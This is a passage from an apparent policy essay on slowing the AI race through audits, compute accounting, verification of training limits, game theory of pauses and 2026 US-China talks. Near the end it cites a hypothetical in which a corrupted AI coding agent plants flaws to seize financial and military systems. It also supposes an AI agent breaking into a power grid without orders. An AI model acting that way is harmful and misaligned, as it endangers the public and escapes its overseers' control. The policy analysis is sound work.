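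Auditors are thus not currently asked to examine most of the panel's high-ranking structural risks, but auditing is not necessarily the right remedy for them. One panellist thought power centralisation especially hard to address because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, and doubted that technical interventions alone could reverse this. Saeri and colleagues also warn that competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. If they succeed, auditors will apply weaker criteria too.

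### Whether an auditor can find a race

Defenders of auditing can reply that auditors see more than this, because structural pressure has to act through decisions inside companies, and auditors can examine those decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the incentives of the people who write safety documents and to look for a culture of corner-cutting. They note that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet its release date. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

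The reply is sound, but it requires a lot of evidence. Suppose one of the five companies planned twelve weeks of safety testing for a model and released it after seven. There may be an innocent explanation, such as early tests going well. To show that competition was responsible, an auditor would need the original plan, the date it was shortened, the reasons given at the time, and the dates of rivals' announcements. The auditor would also need to know what happened before releases when no rival was close.

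Few managers will write in the minutes that they cut testing because of a competitor, so interviews and internal messages would matter as much as formal records. Auditors can conduct interviews across departments and read decision records at the second assurance level, and they get continuous access to internal messages about safety at the third. A company that knows auditors will read its release decisions may record better-sounding reasons for them. Planned and actual testing times are harder to misrepresent, although a company could respond by planning less testing.

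An audit of one company would still show only how that company behaves under pressure. If auditors collected the same figures from all five companies for twenty releases, and found that testing shrank by an average of five weeks after a rival's announcement and by one week otherwise, this would be good evidence that the companies were racing each other. Auditors who work for several developers are well placed to make such comparisons, and Brundage and colleagues list this kind of learning as a benefit of auditing. They also acknowledge that companies worry about secrets leaking through a shared auditor. An independent body that published only the combined figures could reduce that worry.

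An audit of this kind would reach the first grade, making the race visible, as long as testing time remained a reasonable proxy for how much the companies were rushing. To reach the second grade, someone would have to set a standard, such as a minimum testing period, and penalise companies that didn't meet it. Even then, a company could meet the minimum and rush everything else.

Brundage and colleagues hope that the market will supply some of the missing incentive. If audits make safety easier to observe, governments and businesses can favour the developers that do well, and insurers can offer them better terms. This could work for reliability and security, which benefit customers directly. Customers have less reason to favour a developer for slowing the race, because everyone benefits from a slower race, including customers of the fastest company. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation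 for this reason. Governments could require audits of every company that sells to them, but this rule would not bind a foreign developer that has other customers.

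## How compute accounting and verification check a limit on AI development

An auditor at the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would examine a company's chips as well as its records, because forging records is far easier than hiding a building full of hardware. Compute accounting and verification start with inspectors finding out how many AI chips a developer has. They then estimate how much computing those chips have done and ask the developer to account for it.

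*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips suit verification better than a developer's other inputs. Data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are specialised, and frontier projects need thousands of them. The study is a working paper from the research institute RAND and had not yet been peer reviewed. It considers the hardest case, in which one state inspects another that is determined to cheat.

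Suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) to train a single model. Whether anyone could check compliance is a separate question from whether states would agree to the limit.

### From counting chips to searching for hidden ones

Inspectors first need a list of chips. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories can make them. Fewer than two dozen could make advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms. A registry could give each chip an identifier at the factory and record every sale until the chip is destroyed. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues)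 proposes looking for them through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI much more capable than people.

Next the inspectors have to confirm where the chips are. In one method, a server at a known place sends a random message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because even light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without copying the key into another device. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million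 to set up and run for several years.

Inspectors can also check registered chips in person. If a holder has secretly moved 5% of its registered chips and inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. A large diversion is therefore quite easy to catch if the registry is complete, but these checks don't detect chips that were never registered.

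Each holder then declares what its chips did. For a training run, the declaration would include the code, the data, the finished model and snapshots saved during training. No developer would hand these to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using cryptographic commitments instead. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but if the holder later produces a different file, the string will not match. The holder would reveal the files only inside a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together, and only the results of agreed tests would leave the building.

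To check a declaration, inspectors can pick two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training between them on chips they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same model. A developer might fabricate snapshots that pass this test, for instance by splicing together records of different runs. Researchers have proposed further tests to prevent that, such as making the developer process its data in a random order it cannot choose. They have tried some of these tests only in limited experiments, and new ways of cheating might still work.

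A true declaration can still describe a forbidden run, so the inspectors also compare the declared operations with the limit. Then they check that the declared work adds up to all the work the chips did. If the chips were busy for 90 days and the declarations cover only 70 of them, the holder must account for the other 20.

Finally, the inspectors look for undeclared sites. Satellite images, heat, electricity use and sales of specialised components can point to one. A state could build underground or underwater, but it would need more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site. A state needs only one way to evade detection, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole procedure to be about as good as its weakest step.

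### How much 100,000 chips can do

An Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that they achieve 40% of their top speed, a figure engineers call utilisation. A company with 100,000 such chips would then perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If it devoted all its chips to one model, it would pass the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days, and inspectors who came once a quarter could arrive two months after that.

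Now suppose that 5% of the chips, or 5,000, are hidden. In 90 days they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 16% of the limit, and they would need about 19 months to reach it. With a limit this high, verification can still work if inspectors miss a few thousand chips.

A lower limit leaves much less room for error. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The 5,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ in six days.

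For this reason they would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach 10²² operations but about five years to reach 10²⁴. A state hiding 5,000 chips in groups of the permitted size would need 313 sites.

Even that many sites might still be useful for training. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on chips in different continents. In one case, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes their traffic harder to recognise. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. Harack and colleagues conclude that if it can, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

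A company could also hide extra work on registered chips by running them more efficiently than inspectors assume. Suppose the inspectors assume 40% utilisation, but the company achieves 42%. It can then finish all its declared work on about 95% of its chips and use the other 5%, or 5,000 chips, for something else. If the inspectors assume 50% to guard against this, an honest company that manages only 40% will appear to have a fifth of its chip time unaccounted for. Utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, so Baker and colleagues expect the margin of error to remain significant. They suggest that inspectors could offer honest companies technical help to reach the assumed level.

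### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover every step on its own, from declarations to hidden sites, so states could use several at once in case one fails.

Security features built into the AI chips would give the most detailed view. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is an approved version. That software can sign a record of each job, including which code and data produced which model, so inspectors would not have to infer this from outside. A state trying to cheat would attack the chip's own security, and such attacks have succeeded before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. The inspected state would also possess the chips and might even have designed them. Some AI chips already have versions of these features, but engineers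 usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, without altering the chips themselves. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. A large undeclared job would leave traffic that the declared job doesn't explain. Encryption defeats the method unless the holder shares the key, and a cheat could also keep suspicious traffic on links that have no tap. The equipment for the fastest links is often proprietary or shares a package with the chip, so complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign it. The software to analyse the samples does not exist yet, and suitable taps may not either. One funder granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on a closely related design.

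Power meters and other analogue sensors show how hard chips are working but not what they are working on, so inspectors would have to combine sensor readings with reruns of declared jobs. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or the work seems unexpectedly slow, they may also be running an undeclared job. A cheat can keep undeclared work within the margin of error, or declare operations that the chips never performed. Ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but an accurate count might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Converting power readings into a count of operations is also an unsolved problem, because the same chip uses different amounts of energy for different tasks.

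Whistleblowers may know about a violation that no instrument has recorded. A formal whistleblowing programme needs no new technology. Many employees would regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a visit would not single anyone out. They could compare their employer's declaration with what they know. Many people would normally know about a secret project of this size, since OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A state could respond by choosing a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such a team could do more as AI systems take over engineering work.

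Interviews can expose a violation by accident, when answers contradict each other or the declaration. They fail if the few people who know the truth can lie convincingly. Inspectors could start interviewing at short notice. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's consent, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking, as they have for decades. But their targets practise counter-intelligence, and a country with weak agencies would have to rely on another country's findings. Harack and colleagues think spying is unlikely to give reliable, continuous access to the details of everything a rival's data centres compute.

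The six layers give less protection than their number suggests, because they share some weaknesses. Six independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2%. But a small, loyal team would frustrate the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the informants at once. Taps and sensors both depend on casings that nobody can open unnoticed and on trusted chips to analyse the readings. The layers also help one another, because somebody has to tamper with the chip or bypass the meter, and that person may later talk to an inspector.

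### Working equipment and paper designs

The table below shows what existed in spring 2026 and what a hostile inspection would still need. It draws mainly on Ansari's readiness ratings, with additions from Baker and colleagues and from Harack and colleagues.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing for use between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In everyday commercial use | Coverage of data centres that developers own themselves |
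| Software that distinguishes AI training from other work | 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, with cooperative users | Tests against users who disguise their work |
| On-site inspection | Possible now | Enough staff, and some way to cover the time between visits |
| Location checks by signal delay | Suitable security hardware on the H100 | The server network, and stronger protection against tampering |
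| Signed job records from secure chips | Limited versions | Coverage of jobs that run on thousands of chips, and much better security |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Limited experiments | Confidence that new kinds of forgery would fail |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | Counters meant for debugging | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years for the chips to spread |
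| Network taps and their analysis | Mature networking technology, but no complete system | Perhaps only months to build and deploy, but the time and cost at full scale are unknown |
| Neutral data centre | A design | A realistic plan, then joint construction |

Ansari notes that the tools that work today mostly suit a government dealing with companies in its own country, while a treaty between rivals would rely on the least mature ones. Operation counters would need little space on a chip, since one design would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. But they would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, mostly because secure chips must be designed and then replace older ones. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to insist on the counters.

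Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules for computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Much of the difference comes from their preference for devices outside the chip. These can use older manufacturing methods that both sides can supervise, and focused teams might design, build and deploy some of them in as little as several months. But they also say it is still unclear how difficult and costly a large installation would be, and how long it would take. Ansari cites the designers of one such device, who expect good physical security could take several years. The estimate in months is more believable for a simple first device than for a system that a suspicious state would rely on.

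Ansari recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence, so the security does not have to be perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. A secret flaw introduced during design or manufacturing is a bigger danger because every chip in the production run would have it.

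Whether an outsider can trust the measurement therefore depends on who the outsider is. A regulator can learn a good deal from cloud companies' records and inspections of domestic data centres if the companies mostly cooperate. A rival government could get some assurance fairly soon from interviews, whistleblowers and its own spies, but it could not yet rely on the technical layers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will probably be able to get round those layers until researchers make substantial progress.

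### What training records miss

Even an accurate record of training would leave out several ways to make AI more capable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes capability gains that do not come from a better base model. Some need very little computing power, and others use a lot of it after training has finished.

One is inference, which means running a finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer or makes several attempts and combines the results. With one such technique, a model with four billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Neither improvement would appear in a record of training operations.

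Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a teacher above the limit, never releases it, and sells a student below the limit. A rule covering every training run would catch the teacher, but a rule covering only released models would not. Neither rule would catch a student that learns from a teacher trained before the agreement.

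Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained at the limit of 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴, which the 5,000 hidden chips could complete within six days. Small jobs like this fall within the margin of error of most checks. Baker and colleagues confine their method to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to keep governments from prying into smaller ones.

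Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, instructions or other models to work with. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the combination found a previously unknown security flaw. Once people know how a scaffold works, they can copy it freely. Building one takes skill and some inference but no training run, so an inspector who counts computing operations would find almost no evidence of it.

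AI systems can also do AI research. They might write code, run experiments and propose better training methods, and a data centre would log most of this work as inference. Scher and colleagues worry that this could become a feedback loop in which AI systems produce much more capable successors within months or a few years. If a company uses the systems only internally, outsiders may see no sign of the feedback loop for some time.

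Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors account for all large-scale computing instead of training alone, which could close part of this gap. Inspectors would then see a large block of inference and could ask what it was for. To tell research from customer service, they would need to test samples of the prompts and outputs, which are among a company's most sensitive data. This broader accounting would still not help with scaffolds or small fine-tuning jobs.

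### Whether an operation count can stand for pace

A limit on each training run does little to slow a race. In 90 days, the company with 100,000 chips could train three models in succession, each just under 10²⁶ operations, without breaking the rule. The limit restricts the size of each model but not how many the company builds or how soon it releases them.

A quarterly quota on the computing operations a company may use for research and training would limit the pace of development more directly. Experiments use computing power too, so the quota would also slow the search for better methods. A cap on how many chips each developer may own would be simpler to check. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody had hidden chips, and would not need to check what the chips were doing. But the cap would restrict serving customers as much as research, and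 a company could respond by moving chips from customers to research and developing AI as fast as before.

A fixed number of operations also produces more capability over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. The rate is uncertain, so the next table uses two assumed rates, with algorithms becoming three or six times as efficient in a year. Results are in operations at the original efficiency.

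| Efficiency after one year | What the 10²⁶ limit permits | Limit that would hold capability steady | What the hidden 5% can do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Three times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Six times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, the hidden chips can almost produce the model that the agreement originally set out to prevent, even though no one has added any chips. At the lower rate, they would reach that point after about 20 months. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate fewer missing chips each year as the limit falls. If efficiency kept tripling each year, each operation would achieve about 420 times as much as it does today by the time the operation counters were in wide use, which is five and a half years away at best.

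Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms became more efficient. Inspectors could estimate how fast efficiency was rising by comparing models' test scores with their verified operation counts. A company that had found a better algorithm would have a reason to keep it out of the models it submitted, at least until after the next revision of the limit. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but that is much harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because ideas leave nothing physical to inspect.

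The total number of operations spent on research is a reasonable proxy for the pace of AI development over a few months, as long as inspectors include inference and can tell research from ordinary service. It becomes less reliable over several years unless someone revises it often. Baker and colleagues do not expect any limit on computing to hold back a given capability forever. They would use verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If that took longer than expected, states could gain more time by restricting chip manufacturing.

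## Whether verified limits can slow a race

Even if inspectors can check a limit on AI development, developers will keep to it only if they expect to do better by complying than by cheating. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when they can expect this.

### A pause between two developers

Suppose two developers agree to pause for extra safety work. Each can wait or hurry in secret. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, influence and the chance of a disaster.

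| | Second developer waits | Second developer hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | 10 each | 0 for the first, 12 for the second |
| First developer hurries | 12 for the first, 0 for the second | 4 each |

Without inspections, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Hurrying scores 12 rather than 10 if the other waits, and 4 rather than 0 if the other hurries. Both therefore hurry and score 4, although each would score 10 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

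Now suppose that inspectors have a probability p of detecting a secret breach early enough for the other developer to catch up. If they do, both developers end up hurrying and score 4. When its rival is waiting, a developer that cheats therefore scores 4 with probability p and 12 otherwise, which averages 4p + 12(1 − p), or 12 − 8p. A developer that waits scores 10, which is more than 12 − 8p when p is above 0.25. Keeping to the pause is therefore the better choice if inspectors catch more than one breach in four in time.

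The detection probability p needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the prize for hurrying alone. If that prize rises from 12 to 20, cheating yields 20 − 16p on average, so p must exceed 0.625. If the prize is 100, p must exceed about 0.94. A developer that expects the first very powerful AI to bring lasting dominance will keep to a pause only if inspections are close to perfect.

These thresholds assume that the other developer is waiting. If the other developer is hurrying, waiting scores 4 when inspectors expose the rival in time and 0 when they don't, an average of 4p. Hurrying always scores 4, which is more than 4p for any p below 1. So although verification makes restraint possible, it gives two developers who are both hurrying no reason to stop, however good the inspectors are.

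Each developer's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting averages 10q + 4p(1 − q) and hurrying averages (12 − 8p)q + 4(1 − q). The next table shows how large q has to be for waiting to be the better choice.

| Chance of detection in time | Confidence needed, prize of 12 | Confidence needed, prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
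| 30% | 88% | Waiting never pays |
| 50% | 50% | Waiting never pays |
| 70% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 7% | 8% |

Good inspections make up for much of the trust that rivals lack. If inspections have a 90% chance of detecting cheating, a developer can reasonably wait even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

False alarms make a pause harder to keep. If inspectors have a 20% chance of wrongly reporting a breach while both developers are waiting, and both then hurry, waiting is worth only 8.8 and p has to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.25. Compute accounting can produce such false alarms, because an honest company that runs its chips inefficiently can look as if it is hiding work.

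A regulator with power over both developers can penalize breaches, which inspectors cannot do. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches and the regulator imposes a penalty worth 5 points on each developer they catch. If its rival hurries, a developer now averages 1.5 points by hurrying and 2 by waiting. If its rival waits, it averages 5.5 by hurrying and scores 10 by waiting. Waiting is then better in both cases, so the race is no longer stable. Such a regulator is possible for two companies in one country but not for two rival states.

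### What rivals learn about each other

The game treats hurrying as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. When the maximum capability is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

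Teams also care who wins, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They solve the model for three levels of information, each time finding the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

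| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all make disaster more likely. When capabilities are public, the best team cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to chase it. Close races are dangerous because the leader keeps less safety when its lead is smaller. At an enmity of 1, for example, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. The last row shows an exception, where enmity is low and skill matters little. Public information is then safer than private information, partly because a team with a clear lead knows it is ahead.

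In the model, the harmful information is about how capable rivals are, whereas inspectors checking a pause would report whether rivals had kept to it, so it doesn't follow that monitoring makes races worse. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let them escape the race to the bottom, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

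The safest case in the model also can't be achieved in practice, because developers publish test scores with most major releases. The model is more useful for deciding what inspectors should publish. A statement that every developer stayed within its quota gives rivals less reason to race than a table of how much computing each one did.

### Proposals for pacing

Developers' positions in 2026 match the game fairly closely. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. Many people understood that promise to mean waiting even if everyone else hurried, which scores 0 in the game. Anthropic's more recent statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do so fits a developer that would wait once p and q were high enough.

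In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the means to slow down later. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, although people often describe the letter that way.

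In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement that called on all the leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay in favour of a slowdown. His proposal combined the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit with coordination among companies and cooperation between countries.

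The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters wrote in about a week after the letter appeared. The plan, which they call tentative, gives the US government four options.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Under the second option, a company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, which it would have to publish. Auditors would then not need to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

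A third option would let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most when AI systems were speeding up research the most. A fourth would limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. AI Futures Project considers this the best option if done well, but also the easiest to corrupt. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use their subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

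The second option is the closest to the research quota that would suit a race, but it is sensitive to small errors. It leaves 5% of computing power for making models more capable, or 5,000 chips for a company with 100,000. The company could double its capability research by disguising the work of another 5,000 chips as customer service. An inspector who is wrong about utilisation by two percentage points could miss a diversion of that size. AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with broad access inside each company, interviews with whistleblowers and harsh penalties. These measures are probably enough in a country where the government can prosecute people who lie to auditors.

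The group also answers the objection that China would overtake the United States. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. A US limit could therefore gain about a year. The group illustrates the benefit with figures that are made up but not arbitrary. It supposes that a full-speed transition to AI better than top experts carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that pacing by the United States alone could reduce this to around 40%.

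An agreement that included China could gain years or even decades, but its collapse would be more dangerous because idle chips would accumulate during the pause and developers could use them all at once when it ended. In the game, both developers would therefore score less than 4 after a breach. That discourages cheating, but it also makes every false alarm more harmful.

### The United States and China

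The US and Chinese governments held their last official AI dialogue before 2026 in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin another. In Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

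On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his plans for the dialogue. They included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

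Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by China's state news agency, that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence among the fields for more cooperation. Their report does not mention a limit on AI development, inspections or a separate session of the dialogue.

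Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that neither side should use AI to launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He said this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government has explained how it will work in practice. It would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation leaves far less physical evidence than a building full of chips.

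By late November 2026, the two governments had announced no limit on AI development and no inspections. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone's orders, the United States could use the channel to explain that before China treated the break-in as an attack. But the channel doesn't measure how fast either country is developing AI or reduce what a country could gain by hurrying. At best, regular contact may make each side slightly more confident that the other would keep a future agreement.

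### Whether verification is what is missing

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, Fortune reported. This is true of a limit between rival states, because their inspectors could not yet rely on most of the technical methods. It is less convincing for a limit within the United States, where AI Futures Project thinks the government could require American companies to pace development today with almost no preparation.

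The government has already shown that it can restrain AI companies. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, according to Fortune. Those measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones. But an administration that can keep a finished model off the market could probably also require a company to report how it uses its chips.

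Others think the real obstacle is political. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Recent history supports the sceptics, since decades of experience in counting missiles did not keep New START in force. That treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, provided for on-site inspections but expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) recounts.

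Political will is also needed below the level of presidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. Without such agencies, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

A lack of political will is partly a verification problem. A president who can't tell whether the other side is cheating has good reason not to sign an agreement. Better inspections would remove that reason, but they would not persuade a president who wants to win the race.

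Bessent seems closer to that second position. He has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Amodei wants to slow down, even though he also wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

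The game shows how both views can be consistent. Suppose that falling behind scores −20 instead of 0. The detection threshold stays at 0.25, because a developer whose rival keeps the pause never falls behind. But the developer must be more confident that its rival will wait. With a 90% chance of detection, it must be 32% sure, up from 7%, and with a 50% chance it must be 86% sure, up from 50%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory therefore has a strong case against a poorly verified pause and a much weaker one against a well-verified pause. Valuing American dominance for its own sake, however, does raise the detection threshold, because it increases the prize for hurrying.

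Hurrying may also be less dangerous than supporters of a pause believe. China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls for pacing as "fear-mongering". If hurrying were safe, both developers might score 10 or more by doing it, and a pause would gain them nothing. Or the danger may be real but the rival far behind. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If the same were true of its models, the United States could slow down alone at little risk, but AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months suggests a much closer race. Better measurement could help settle how close it is, though Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful about publishing the answer.

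The last objection is that inspectors could steal what they inspect. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs, and China called the charge groundless. Amid such accusations, each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. AI Futures Project expects a drawback even to publication, because a company forced to publish all its safety research would keep its best algorithms out of that research, making it less relevant to the models that matter.

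But racing also leaks secrets, because American companies are not secure against a determined state. China might obtain a powerful model soon after one of them builds it. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that a company that slows down and improves its security could gain a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. A neutral data centre could also limit what inspectors learn, though it exists only as a design.

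### How verified limits do on the test

Today, verified limits do not slow the AI race between the United States and China. Limits on research computing pass the first two questions of the test, because that computing tracks the pace of development well enough over a few months. They fail the third between the two countries, because neither could yet trust a count of the other's computing operations. They fail the fourth and fifth everywhere, because no government has set a limit on research computing, let alone one that binds every leading developer.

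The US government could quickly reach the second grade domestically, if it wanted to, by sending auditors into the few leading companies, setting a quota and punishing breaches. Those companies would then have much less to fear from one another. The quota would not directly restrain Chinese developers, and political support for it would probably last only as long as the American lead.

The third grade needs a shared limit, a detection rate comfortably above the threshold, and enough confidence on both sides for them to slow down at about the same time. Engineers can achieve the detection rate, perhaps within several years if governments fund the work. The two governments must agree on the limit themselves, and so far they have not announced any talks about one.

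## What the tools can do about concentrated power

A quota that halves every AI developer's computing power may slow the race, but it also keeps the leader in front. Tools like this can therefore help concentrate power, depending on who is ahead when they take effect and who runs the inspections.

Power can pass to a few people in at least three ways, and addressing each takes different tools. A few firms can dominate the market because they own the chips and the best models. A small group inside a firm or a government can use AI to seize control of a country. A state can stop needing its citizens' cooperation because AI does the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

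One route to concentrated power can lead to another. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical year in which a handful of AI coding agents write nearly all new software at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence secretly corrupts one of the agents and uses the flaws that agent plants to gain control of financial and military systems. The scenario shows why controlling one model gives an attacker more power when the market has only a few.

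### A coup without accomplices

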